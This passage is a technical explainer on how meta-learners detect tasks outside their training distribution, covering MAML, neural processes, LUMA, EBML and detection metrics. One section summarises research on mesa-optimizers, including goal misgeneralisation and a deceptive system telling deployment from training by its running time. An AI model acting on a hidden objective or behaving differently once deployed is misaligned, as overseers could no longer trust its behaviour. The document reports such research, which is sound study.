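# How meta-learners can detect tasks outside their training distribution and fall back safely

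## Meta-learning and the tasks it was not trained for

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called a meta-learner, trains on many small problems so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. An ordinary image classifier may need thousands of labelled pictures, while a meta-learner may need only five. It can use so few because during training it learns much of what its problems have in common, and it relies on those assumptions to fill the gaps between the examples. This works very well when the new problem is of the same sort, but when it isn't, the same assumptions lead to a wrong answer, often with nothing in the output to show that it is wrong.

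Researchers have proposed several defences, including tests that flag unfamiliar tasks, training that limits the damage such tasks cause, and a fallback to an ordinary learning method. One system can combine several of these.

### Learning sine curves

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) uses a toy example that many later papers have copied. Every task is a sine wave. The amplitude varies between tasks from 0.1 to 5.0 and the phase from 0 to π, while the inputs x always lie between −5 and 5. Together these define the task distribution, from which all the meta-training tasks are drawn.

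The learner receives a few points from each wave, called the support set, and adapts to them. It then predicts the wave's height at other points, called the query set. *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination* (2025) follows the same scheme with 5 or 10 support points. It tests on 1,000 new waves of 1,000 evenly spaced points each, and every point outside the support set is a query.

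Meta-training works by making the query error small. In Finn and colleagues' method, MAML, the network starts each task from the same weights $\theta$ and takes a gradient step on the support set of task $i$:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(f_\theta)$$

The algorithm then measures the loss of the adapted network on new points from the same wave, and adjusts the starting weights so that this later loss falls, summed over a batch of waves:

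$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(f_{\theta_i'})$$

So a whole task plays the part that a single example plays in ordinary training.

The result is a learned prior, a set of assumptions about new tasks that nobody wrote down. Finn and colleagues could see it in the curves. When all the support points fell in one half of the input range, the adapted network still drew roughly the right wave in the other half, where it had no data. A second network, which they trained on all the waves pooled together and then fine-tuned on the same few points, could not do this. (Pooling gives contradictory answers for the same x, since one wave is up where another is down.)

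Meta-learning is attractive because it can fill in the half of the curve that has no data, but this is also what makes it dangerous. Suppose the five points come from a straight line. Small changes to the starting weights turn one wave into another, so the adapted network will quite likely predict something wavelike where there are no points. The line is an out-of-distribution (OOD) task, meaning one that the task distribution would never or hardly ever produce. A sine wave can be OOD too. *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (Park, Almecija et al., 2026) gives the example of a task family made up of sines with different phases and amplitudes but the same frequency, and a wave of another frequency falls outside that family.

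### Four kinds of meta-learner

MAML learns an initialisation, a set of starting weights from which it adapts to each new task by ordinary gradient descent. It can therefore continue adapting for more steps than it was trained for. Finn and colleagues trained for performance after one gradient step, but found that the loss on new sine tasks kept falling with further steps.

Other meta-learners adapt without changing their weights. They take the support set as an input, along with the query, and predict in one forward pass. Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, built such a system to get the quick inference of Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method that starts from an explicit prior over functions, without their heavy computation. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) describes the architecture. An encoder $h$ turns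 each support pair into a vector, the network averages these into $r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(x_i, y_i)$, and a decoder takes $r$ and a query input and returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The decoder gets all its information about the task from $r$. Park and colleagues, who propose a competing method, argue that this compression makes it harder to tell OOD tasks from familiar ones.

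Prior-fitted networks (PFNs), introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), also adapt in one pass. The designer specifies a prior as a generator of synthetic datasets. A transformer receives part of each dataset and learns to predict the labels of the rest. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is high when the model assigns the data low probability. *$\alpha$-PFN* (2026) explains that this training makes the transformer approximate the correct Bayesian prediction for whatever prior the designer chose. The 2021 paper reached such predictions orders of magnitude faster than two standard methods of approximate inference. But even a perfect Bayesian prediction is wrong if the prior is wrong, and nobody knows at training time which task a user will bring. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) therefore requires the prior to be as broad as possible.

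A learned optimizer is a neural network that proposes another model's weight updates, in place of a fixed rule such as gradient descent. Its task is an entire training run, so a flaw in the optimizer can do damage at every step. Finn and colleagues trace the idea to the early 1990s and distinguish MAML from it, because MAML's updates are ordinary gradient steps.

Meta-learning is also used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. A recurrent network, which has a memory, trains in many environments. In a new environment its weights stay fixed, and it adapts through what accumulates in its memory as it acts. The usual references are two systems from 2016, RL² by Duan and colleagues and the agent in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* by Wang and colleagues.

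Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, identify those two as the research closest to producing mesa-optimizers, learned models that themselves search for good outputs according to some internal objective. Training scores the model's behaviour and not its internal objective, so the learned policy "only has to perform well" on the training data, and many different internal algorithms can do that. In their toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to red things" earn the same reward until the doors turn blue, when the agent may navigate competently to the wrong object. The paper is theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues judged that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers. The part of their argument that bears on meta-learning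 holds even if the learned algorithm has no internal objective, because training constrains its behaviour only on the training tasks, and its behaviour on all other tasks is a by-product of the optimisation.

### Four departures from training

"All other tasks" covers some very different situations, and a check that catches one of them can miss another.

The function may be familiar while the inputs are new. *Bayesian Meta-Learning Through Variational Gaussian Processes* (2021) includes a test of this sort, with training on sine waves over the usual range of inputs and testing on inputs from −5 to 10. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a precise standard for transformers that learn from examples in their input (in-context learning). Any n + 1 distinct points determine a polynomial of degree n, wherever they lie, so a transformer that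 had really learned to fit polynomials could do so over any range of inputs. Transformers reliably fitted functions when examples and queries came from the training distribution of inputs, but systematically failed when the inputs could come from anywhere, even though the examples still determined the function.

The function itself can also be new. *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning* (2019) trains on sine waves with amplitudes from 0.1 to 3.0, frequencies from 0.8 to 1.0 and phases from 0 to π/2, then tests on amplitudes from 3.0 to 5.0, frequencies from 1.0 to 1.2 and phases from π/2 to π. The test functions are still sine waves, and much closer to the training tasks than a straight line would be. This distance matters, because a small step outside the training range, such as an amplitude of 5.1 in Finn and colleagues' setup, probably would not do much harm. The label "OOD" covers both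 harmful shifts, which are changes in the data that materially lower accuracy, and benign shifts, which do not.

The queries can also drift away from their own support set, as when the support points of a wave all lie near x = 0 and the queries start at x = 4. Garg, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, distinguished this from a shift between training and use. They trained transformers from scratch on linear functions, matched the accuracy of the optimal least-squares estimate, and found that in-context learning was possible under both kinds of shift. This is more encouraging than the 2025 result but compatible with it, because handling particular shifts on linear functions is much easier than being accurate on any inputs. A test that examines only the support set will miss drifting queries, because it passes the task before they arrive.

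Last, a run can go on for longer than any run in training. Hubinger and colleagues count a different running time, or access to more memories, as a distributional shift. They raise this while discussing how a deceptive system might tell deployment from training, but it also applies to systems that are not deceptive. If a learned optimizer's training runs all stopped at update 1,000, update 1,001 is outside its training distribution even on a familiar task. MAML's extra gradient steps show that longer runs need not hurt performance, at least where each step is still a step of gradient descent.

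### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each task a score, higher for more foreign, and raises an alarm above some threshold. Suppose one scores 20 familiar tasks and 20 foreign ones like this:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Foreign tasks | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random foreign task outscores a random familiar one. Each of the fifteen foreign tasks at score 4 outscores 19 familiar tasks, each of the four at score 2 outscores 10, and the one at score 0 outscores none. The foreign task therefore scores higher in 325 of the 400 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score familiar tasks higher than foreign ones.

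AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working alarm has to use a specific one. A common measure for this case is the true-positive rate at 5% false positives. With foreign tasks as the positive class, 5% false positives means one false alarm among the 20 familiar tasks. A threshold just above 3 meets that limit and catches 15 of the 20 foreign tasks, a true-positive rate of 75%.

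FPR95 instead fixes the true-positive rate at 95% and measures the false-positive rate at that threshold. To catch 19 of the 20 foreign tasks, the threshold has to drop to just above 1, which also flags ten of the 20 familiar tasks, so FPR95 is 50%. Some papers, however, treat the familiar class as positive. For them, 95% means accepting 19 of the 20 familiar tasks, and the false positives are the five foreign tasks that are also accepted, so FPR95 is 25%. The detector and its scores are the same in both cases, so a comparison of two papers that ignores the choice of positive class can be off by 25 percentage points.

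### Foreign examples inside familiar tasks

A detector can look for a foreign task or for a foreign example. A foreign example is a single query that doesn't belong to the current task, even if the task itself is ordinary. For instance, a photograph of a motorcycle is a foreign example when the support set shows sunflowers. Papers tend to conflate the two. Park and colleagues' method scores the support set as a whole, but the two earlier papers they cite when introducing OOD tasks both detect foreign examples.

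*OOD-MAML* (Jeong and Kim, 2020) adapts a separate yes-or-no classifier to each class in the support set. A classifier trained only on positive examples would learn to output yes for every input, so meta-training also produces fake examples. A gradient step moves these towards the class in question, and they serve as the negatives. The method treats a query as foreign if every classifier's output falls below a threshold. With the threshold set to accept a nominal 95% of familiar examples, it rejected 99% of foreign examples on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters (an FPR95 of about 1%), and 68% on miniImageNet, a set of object photographs.

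The second figure makes the method look better than it is. Jeong and Kim set the threshold on meta-training tasks, intending it to accept 95% of familiar queries. Their test sets held equal numbers of familiar and foreign queries, so the reported detection accuracy of 62% on miniImageNet implies that the detector accepted only about 56% of the familiar queries there. The same calculation gives the intended 95% on Omniglot.

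In *Meta-Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space*, Iwata and Kumagai (2022) use a neural network shared by all tasks to map each example to a vector. They fit a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, to the support vectors and score a query as foreign if the mixture has low density at its vector. Meta-training maximizes a smoothed version of the AUROC, using examples from other training tasks as the foreign ones. The AUROC reached 0.992 on Omniglot and 0.673 on miniImageNet.

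For two of their tests, Iwata and Kumagai meta-trained on miniImageNet and then switched to other datasets. In the first, the support set came from CIFAR10 (small photographs) and the foreign examples from SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). The second swapped the two datasets. One baseline, a prototypical network, which compares queries with class averages, scored 0.799 on the first test and 0.199 on the second when combined with an existing OOD scoring technique called ODIN. The two scores add up to almost exactly 1, which is what would happen if the detector rated house numbers as foreign whatever the support set contained. Iwata and Kumagai interpret the result similarly, as an effect of meta-training on miniImageNet. The baseline failed badly at detecting foreign examples in the second test. But a task made of house numbers is foreign to a learner meta-trained only on miniImageNet,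 so the baseline's score was picking up information that a detector of foreign tasks would need.

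## The view that the learner's own model of tasks can raise the alarm

A detector of foreign tasks needs a standard for what a familiar task looks like. A meta-learner already trains on many familiar tasks, so one proposal is to build the standard during that training. The designer makes the learned prior an explicit probability distribution over tasks, instead of leaving it implicit in starting weights or an encoder. The learner then computes the negative log-likelihood of each new support set under that distribution and flags the task as foreign if the value is high.

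The main attraction is that the learner uses the same distribution for its predictions and its alarm. Conditioning the distribution on the support set gives a prediction for each query, and evaluating it on the support set gives the alarm score before any query arrives. Nobody has to collect out-of-distribution tasks for training.

### Two points and a slope

Suppose every familiar task is a straight line through the origin, y = wx. The slope w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every label has random noise of variance 0.01. A new support set has two examples, at x = 1 and x = 2.

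The prior already fixes the joint distribution of the two labels. Both have mean 0, because w does. The label at input x has variance x² + 0.01, and the two labels have covariance 1 × 2 = 2, because a change of slope moves them together. Their covariance matrix is therefore

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 2 \\ 2 & 4.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the NLL of a pair of labels $y$ is

$$\text{NLL}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(y^\top S^{-1} y + \log\det S + 2\log 2\pi\right)$$

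The terms $\log\det S$ and $2\log 2\pi$ depend only on the inputs and together contribute 0.34 here. The term $y^\top S^{-1} y$ measures how badly the labels fit the prior. Labels of 0.5 and 1.0 lie exactly on a line of slope 0.5 and have an NLL of about 0.47. Labels of 0.5 and −1.0 have an NLL of about 40.4, so they are roughly 10¹⁷ times less probable.

All of that difference comes from the second label. With only the first point, both tasks score about 1.05 because their labels there are the same. Given that label, the model predicts 0.99 at x = 2, with a standard deviation of 0.22. A label of 1.0 is very close to this prediction, while −1.0 is about nine standard deviations away.

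An unusual slope raises the score much less than a broken line does. The prior produces slopes beyond ±3 only about three times in a thousand, yet the labels 3 and 6, which lie on a line of slope 3, have an NLL of just 4.8. The same distance from the average task therefore raises the score only a little in directions in which familiar tasks vary, but a lot in all others.

In a model like this, the learner's error bars are useless for detecting unfamiliar tasks, because the variance of a Gaussian posterior depends on the inputs and not on their labels. After the labels 0.5 and 1.0, the model predicts 1.50 at x = 3, with a standard deviation of 0.17. After 0.5 and −1.0, it predicts −0.90 with the same standard deviation, even though the line behind this prediction misses both support points by a wide margin (it passes through −0.30 at x = 1, where the label was 0.5). The variance measures how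 much ambiguity a small support set leaves if the prior is right, an assumption that the NLL of the support set tests.

### From a slope to a neural network

Most tasks are not lines through the origin, but the calculation works for any model that is linear in its unknown weights. Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, used this fact in an algorithm named ALPaCA. A neural network turns each input into a vector of features φ(x), which all tasks share. Only the last layer K differs between tasks:

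$$y = K^\top \phi(x) + \text{noise}$$

Meta-training learns the features together with a Gaussian prior over K. One example is predicting human driving, where the car's physics are known but the driver's intent is unknown. The shared features can represent what all drivers have in common, and the posterior over K adapts to the current driver, with an exact update after each observation.

Harrison and colleagues train the system by conditioning on a random number of points from a training task and minimizing the NLL of the next label. These one-step scores add up to the NLL of a whole support set. In the example above, 1.05 for the first label and 39.3 for the second add up to 40.4. ALPaCA therefore had everything needed for an alarm, although Harrison and colleagues presented it as a faster and more data-efficient replacement for Gaussian process regression in robotics.

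Park and colleagues extend the idea from the last layer to the whole network. Their method, LUMA, first appeared in 2022 under the name UnLiMiTD. A deep network is not linear in its weights, so they replace it by a first-order approximation around some point $\theta_0$:

$$f(\theta, x) - f(\theta_0, x) \approx J(\theta_0, x)\,(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here J is the Jacobian, the derivative of the output with respect to every weight. The right-hand side is linear in the change of weights $\theta - \theta_0$, so it can serve as a regression model in which J plays the part that x played above. LUMA puts a Gaussian prior with mean μ and covariance Σ on that change. For K support inputs X with one label each, the labels Y then have a normal distribution with mean Jμ and covariance

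$$S = J \Sigma J^\top + \sigma^2 I$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The alarm score follows in closed form:

$$\text{NLL}(X, Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left((Y - J\mu)^\top S^{-1} (Y - J\mu) + \log\det S + K\log 2\pi\right)$$

Setting J = (1, 2), μ = 0, Σ = 1 and σ² = 0.01 gives the two-point example. Meta-training adjusts $\theta_0$, μ and Σ by gradient descent to lower this same NLL on the training tasks, so the NLL is both the training loss and the alarm score. Linearising only the last layer gives ALPaCA, apart from a bias term. This linearisation is exact, whereas linearising the full network is an approximation.

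The covariance Σ is impractically large for big networks, since a million weights would need a matrix with 10¹² entries. Park and colleagues therefore let the weights vary only along a few directions, ten in the experiments on sine waves, and learn one variance for each. They use the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix, which are the directions in which changing the weights alters the predictions most. Random directions worked about as well on small networks but did worse than MAML on an image problem. Another variant kept all directions and fixed Σ to the identity matrix. It did well on images, but on sine waves its learned covariance lacked the periodic pattern that a family of waves should have.

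Park and colleagues also compared the learned prior with the true one. After meta-training on waves of the form A sin(x + φ) + 1, the mean of the learned prior was a cosine of amplitude 1.5 around a height of 1. They give the theoretical amplitude as 2.5 and describe the two as close. The theoretical amplitude is probably closer to 1.5 than that, because waves with different phases partly cancel. If amplitudes are uniform between 0.1 and 5 and phases between 0 and π, the average wave has an amplitude of 2.55 × 2/π, or about 1.6.

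One Gaussian is a poor description of training tasks that come from several families. When Park and colleagues trained on waves and lines together, the mean of a single Gaussian ended up at a height between the two families and matched neither. A prior that covers the space between its families also gives a fairly good score to foreign tasks that lie there. LUMA can therefore use a mixture of α Gaussians, with shared features and a separate μ and Σ for each family:

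$$\text{NLL}_{\text{mix}} = \log\alpha - \log\sum_{j=1}^{\alpha} \exp(-\text{NLL}_j)$$

A support set needs to fit only one family to get a low mixture NLL. For example, a set with an NLL of 1 under one family and 50 under the other has a mixture NLL of 1.69. The designer chooses α but doesn't have to label the training tasks by family. To make a prediction, LUMA picks the Gaussian under which the support set is most probable and conditions it on that set. Using a mixture also improved accuracy on waves and lines, where the mean squared error from five support points was 0.0024, compared with 0.0454 for a single Gaussian.

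### Waves, lines and parabolas

Park and colleagues tested the alarm on the waves just described, on lines and on parabolas, all with inputs between −5 and 5. The lines have the form ax, with slopes from −1 to 1. The parabolas have the form a(x − φ)² + 0.5, with a between −0.2 and 0.2 and φ between −2 and 2. In one experiment they trained on waves alone, so both lines and parabolas were foreign. In the other they trained on waves and lines, so only parabolas were foreign.

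The comparison includes conditional neural processes and a transformer version of them. PLATIPUS and BaMAML are probabilistic extensions of MAML that estimate uncertainty by sampling. Deep kernel transfer runs a Gaussian process on features from a neural network. Each cell gives the AUROC with 5 and with 10 support points.

| Method | Trained on waves | Trained on waves and lines |
|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.994 / 1.000 |
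| Conditional neural process | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.509 / 0.511 |
| Transformer neural process | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.522 / 0.534 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.820 / 0.944 | 0.668 / 0.836 |
| BaMAML | 0.671 / 0.847 | 0.528 / 0.579 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 0.253 / 0.471 | 0.195 / 0.423 |

LUMA's scores are nearly perfect, but the test is quite easy. The wave A sin(x + φ) equals (A cos φ) sin x + (A sin φ) cos x, so with the frequency and vertical offset fixed, a wave has two unknown numbers. Two points usually determine them, and every further point is a check, so five support points provide three checks and ten provide eight. A line or parabola will hardly ever pass them all. The families also have different vertical offsets. Waves oscillate around 1, lines pass through 0 and parabolas have their vertex at 0.5, so even an almost flat task from one family doesn't fit another. A wave of slightly different frequency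 would have been a harder test, and perhaps a more realistic one.

When trained on waves alone, the neural processes did almost as well as LUMA, so an explicit distribution over tasks was hardly necessary. The explicit distribution had an advantage when training included two families and the neural processes fell to chance. Park and colleagues attribute this drop to the encoder compressing each support set into a single vector. The two experiments are not a clean comparison, because the second also removes the lines from the foreign tasks. But LUMA scored 0.994, so five points were enough to tell the parabolas from the training tasks, and the neural processes failed to use that information.

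The results for deep kernel transfer are odder. They include an AUROC of 0.195, which means that a task from outside the training distribution was scored as more familiar than one from inside it about four times out of five. Park and colleagues explain that the method's uncertainty measures how far a single input lies from others in feature space, which reveals little about whole tasks. That would account for an AUROC near 0.5, but not for one so far below it.

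LUMA's prior also improved the predictions, which a separate detector would leave unchanged. From five points on a wave, its mean squared error was 0.0026, against 0.0485 for the conditional neural process. When only ten waves were available for meta-training, the errors were 0.0204 and 1.98. So at least for smooth curves, a designer who cares only about accuracy on familiar tasks might still choose LUMA, and would get the alarm as well. When the task was to predict an object's orientation from images, LUMA did better than deep kernel transfer with five images (average errors of 18.9 and 21.3 degrees) but worse with ten (7.7 and 3.9 degrees). The detection scores in the table come only from the one-dimensional curves.

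LUMA is also limited to regression because its formulas assume Gaussian noise on a numerical label. A class label such as "sunflower" has no such noise, and Park and colleagues leave classification for future work.

### Familiar functions at unfamiliar inputs

LUMA's NLL is computed from the probability of the labels given the inputs, and it has no term for whether the inputs themselves are plausible. In the example of the two points, suppose the inputs move from 1 and 2 to 100 and 200 while the slope stays at 0.5. The labels become 50 and 100, and the NLL rises only from 0.47 to 5.1, about as much as it does for a line of slope 3 at the old inputs. The rise comes from the larger variance of the labels, not from any misfit.

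This is the right answer for true straight lines, since the same slope and intercept apply everywhere. But a neural network's features at x = 100 may be arbitrary if all its training inputs were below 5. ALPaCA has the same limitation, and *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (2019) describes the underlying assumption that the distribution of inputs does not depend on the task.

In *Secure Out-of-Distribution Task Generalization with Energy-Based Models*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) try to address two weaknesses they see in earlier Bayesian meta-learners. First, these learners model labels given inputs, so their uncertainty may not rise when a familiar function comes with unfamiliar inputs. Second, they usually assume a simple distribution over tasks, such as a Gaussian, which real collections of tasks may not resemble.

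Their method, energy-based meta-learning (EBML), models inputs and labels jointly, using energy functions. An energy function E is a neural network that outputs a single number, and it defines a probability through

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}$$

Low energy means high probability, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An energy function can represent a distribution of almost any shape, but Z is intractable, so training has to avoid computing it. A sampler generates artificial data from the current model by noisy gradient steps, and training then lowers the energy of the real data and raises the energy of the artificial data.

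EBML has two energy functions. An existing meta-learner first turns the support set into a task representation φ. For a conditional neural process this is the vector that its encoder outputs, and for many image classifiers it is the set of class averages. The data energy $E_\omega(x, y, \varphi)$ is high when an example is implausible for a task with that representation. The prior energy $E_\lambda(\varphi)$ is high when the representation itself is unlike those of the training tasks. The alarm score adds them:

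$$\text{Energy Sum} = \sum_j E_\omega(x_j, y_j, \varphi) + E_\lambda(\varphi)$$

This takes one forward pass, and any meta-learner that produces such a representation can supply φ. The sum is only approximately proportional to the task's negative log-likelihood, although Chen and colleagues describe it as proportional. The full likelihood would average over all possible φ, while the score uses only the φ that the encoder returns. The score also omits the normalising constant of the data energy, which depends on φ.

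EBML's test on sine waves is harder than LUMA's because the foreign tasks are sine waves too. Training uses amplitudes from 1 to 4, phases from 0 to π/2 and a single frequency, with two to five support points. A foreign wave differs in only one property, which is its amplitude (0.1 to 0.8 or 4.2 to 5), its phase (0.6π to 0.75π) or its frequency (10 to 25% higher). EBML reached an AUROC of 0.977 and an FPR95 of 14.2%, while the best FPR95 of any other method was 32.0%.

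The prior energy accounts for much of that result, since FPR95 was 29.4% with the data energy alone. This makes sense because a wave with an unfamiliar phase or amplitude is still a combination of sin x and cos x, with unusual coefficients. It resembles the line of slope 3 rather than the broken line, so a score that measures only how well the examples fit the representation will tend to pass it. Chen and colleagues also added a Gaussian prior to the score of a conditional neural process. FPR95 fell from 38.4% to 34.4%, a much smaller gain, which supports their claim that the flexible shape of the energy function matters.

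They then tested EBML on DrugOOD, a benchmark in which each task is to predict how strongly molecules bind to a target, given 10 to 50 measured examples. The tasks group molecules by size, and the foreign tasks contain sizes that training did not cover. Here the inputs shift, and EBML's FPR95 was 1.4%. The data energy alone achieved 2.2%, so this time most of the detection performance came from modelling inputs and labels jointly. An otherwise identical version trained to model only labels given inputs was significantly worse at detecting the foreign molecules.

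Predictions were also much less accurate on the foreign tasks. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by the squared correlation between predictions and measurements. EBML averaged 0.533 on familiar tasks and 0.071 on foreign ones, where none of the other methods exceeded 0.066. An alarm that flags the foreign tasks therefore flags predictions that are nearly worthless. But since molecular size defines the groups, a simple size check might have caught most of the foreign tasks too, and the main comparison does not include one.

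The image classification tests used Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets, with five classes per task and one labelled image per class. Training used seven datasets, including birds, aircraft, fungi and handwritten characters. The foreign tasks came from five others, including traffic signs, digits and everyday photographs. EBML's FPR95 was 6.7% on top of one existing classifier and 3.6% on top of another, compared with 43.6% and 23.8% for the best competing scores.

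Shifts milder than a change of dataset are much harder to detect. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Gaussian Mixture based Task Generative Model for Robust Meta-Learning*, also learn an explicit density over image-classification tasks. Their system represents each task by the average of its class averages and fits a mixture of Gaussians to those vectors during meta-training. They trained it on four datasets of birds, textures, aircraft and fungi, and created out-of-distribution tasks by applying a blur or pencil-drawing filter to images from the same datasets. The system detected these tasks with an AUROC of 0.757. Ordinary meta-learners, with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to their task vectors only after training, reached between 0.560 and 0.727. When Zhang and colleagues removed the task-level mixture from their own training, the score fell to 0.702. Learning the density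 during meta-training therefore helped, but the alarm would still be wrong too often to rely on alone.

### Scores that rank tasks backwards

The main weakness of this approach is that a learned probability can be systematically wrong. Chen and colleagues scored several Bayesian meta-learners by two measures, the average NLL of the support labels and the standard deviation the model predicts for them. The AUROCs on waves and molecules were as follows.

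| Model and score | Sine waves | DrugOOD |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional neural process, NLL | 0.956 | 0.173 |
| Conditional neural process, standard deviation | 0.227 | 0.936 |
| F-PACOH-GP, NLL | 0.918 | 0.377 |
| F-PACOH-GP, standard deviation | 0.495 | 0.817 |
| MetaFun, NLL | 0.963 | 0.835 |
| MetaFun, standard deviation | 0.766 | 0.857 |
| EBML, Energy Sum | 0.977 | 0.998 |

The conditional neural process's NLL detected foreign waves very well, with an AUROC of 95.6%, but it ranked tasks backwards on molecules, with an AUROC of 17.3%. Its standard deviation showed the opposite pattern. A user who chose the NLL because it worked on waves would have had an alarm worse than none on molecules. Reversing the score's sign would have fixed the alarm on molecules but broken it on waves.

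The NLL of a label depends on the predicted spread as well as on the error, which may explain why the two scores trade places. When a prediction is off by 1, the NLL is 5.3 if the model predicted a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 1.4 if it predicted a standard deviation of 1. So if a model is overconfident on familiar molecules and predicts a wider spread on foreign ones, the NLL can fall on the foreign tasks, where it should rise. On waves, the spread was narrower for foreign tasks, and the NLL rose. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits all four numbers for the conditional neural process.

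Reversed rankings are well known from work on single images. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) recounts a 2019 finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that several kinds of generative model assign higher likelihood to many foreign images than to images like those they trained on. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) reports AUROCs of 0.32 and 0.24 for two such models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the foreign images.

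Energy functions do better on this test, but how much better depends on the training. A 2019 energy model had an AUROC of 0.63 on the same house numbers, and the 2020 paper's improved training method raised this to 0.91. On a set of textures, the 2019 model scored 0.48, no better than guessing. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021) concludes that energy models also have difficulty with high-dimensional data, though less than normalizing flows, one of the model types with reversed rankings. Using an energy function therefore does not guarantee results as good as EBML's on molecules and image tasks. Detection may be easier for EBML than for a detector of single images, because EBML's prior energy works on a compact task representation, but its data energy still has to handle the examples themselves.

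A designer therefore also cannot verify this kind of alarm on familiar tasks alone. The conditional neural process in the table predicted familiar molecules slightly better than EBML did, with an average squared correlation of 0.540 against 0.533, yet its NLL ranked foreign tasks backwards.

### Moving a flagged task back towards familiar ones

LUMA stops at the score and leaves the response to the user. EBML includes a response of its own. Once the Energy Sum has flagged a task as foreign, the method adjusts a set of task-specific parameters ζ, which shift the representation φ, by gradient descent on

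$$\min_\zeta \; \sum_j E_\omega(x_j, y_j, \varphi) + \max\left(E_\lambda(\varphi) - m,\; 0\right)$$

The threshold m is the average prior energy of the training tasks. The second term pushes φ towards the familiar region only while φ is less plausible than an average training task. The data energy in the first term keeps φ consistent with the support set throughout. For image classification, the underlying classifier's ordinary loss replaces the data energy. When Chen and colleagues applied this process to foreign image tasks, the class averages moved apart and accuracy on the queries rose.

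When the score is high, the method imposes the learned prior more firmly, even though a high score means that the prior probably does not fit the task. The aim is to limit overfitting. Five labelled images are very little data for setting the task-specific parameters of an image network, and without some constraint gradient descent can fit them perfectly and learn nothing that carries over to the queries. Even a poorly suited prior learned from other photographs may therefore be better than no constraint.

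The adaptation step raised average accuracy on the five foreign image datasets only slightly, from 59.16% to 60.15%. All five improved, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, though each figure has a margin of error of about one point. If those errors are independent, the average gain has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6 points, so it is probably real for these trained models. The interval does not cover variation from retraining them. Some of the gain is not specific to foreign tasks, because Chen and colleagues found that the same procedure raised accuracy on the seven familiar datasets by an average of 0.44 points.

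The improvement on molecules was no larger. On tasks outside the training distribution, the average squared correlation was 0.071 for EBML and 0.066 for the plain conditional neural process, so a detector that found nearly all of these tasks could barely improve the predictions.

The step could harm performance on some tasks. If a meta-learner trained on waves receives points from a straight line, the step will tend to make the prediction more wavelike, and the data energy counteracts this only at the support points. This is negative transfer, in which knowledge from earlier tasks worsens performance on a new one. Chen and colleagues name it as a limitation of their method, acknowledging that some foreign tasks may do better if the learner adapts from scratch, without the prior energy. They suggest that future versions should adapt selectively. The Energy Sum alone cannot make that selection,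 because it measures how foreign a task is, not whether the old knowledge would help.

Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, address negative transfer by estimating which earlier tasks a new one resembles. Their prior for each task depends on a vector that describes the task's causal mechanism, so the learner borrows mainly from tasks that work in a similar way and less from those that merely look alike in the data. When a new task has too few examples to reveal its mechanism, experts judge which of two earlier tasks is causally closer to it, and the method allows for errors in these judgments. Mäkinen and colleagues report less negative transfer in simulations and in a large clinical application that uses knowledge about some diseases to help predict others. Expert comparisons are feasible in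 medicine because a doctor can often tell which of two diseases is more like a third, but they are not available to a system that has to adapt within seconds and without supervision.

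## The view that robust training makes detection less necessary

EBML flagged nearly all the foreign molecules but could barely improve its predictions for them. Detection comes too late to change how the learner was trained, so some researchers work on the training itself, to make the learner's errors on bad tasks smaller whether or not those tasks are flagged. A learner trained this way needs no detection threshold and doesn't depend on a score that might rank tasks backwards.

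Ordinary meta-training gives little protection because it minimises the average loss. If one task in a thousand is hard, cutting its loss from 10 to 5 lowers the average by only 0.005, while cutting the loss of every other task by 0.01 lowers it by about twice as much. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a humanoid robot that quickly learns to walk on ordinary roads but may struggle on rough ones. Failure on rough roads would barely change an average taken mostly over ordinary roads.

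Robust training suits OOD tasks that occur in training but are rare, since it only has to give them more weight. Tasks that never occur in training are harder to handle this way, because a person or a program has to invent them first.

### Ten tasks and three objectives

Let $\ell_\tau(\theta)$ be the query loss on task τ after a learner with parameters θ has adapted to the support set. Ordinary meta-training minimises the average of this loss over the task distribution p:

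$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\left[\ell_\tau(\theta)\right]$$

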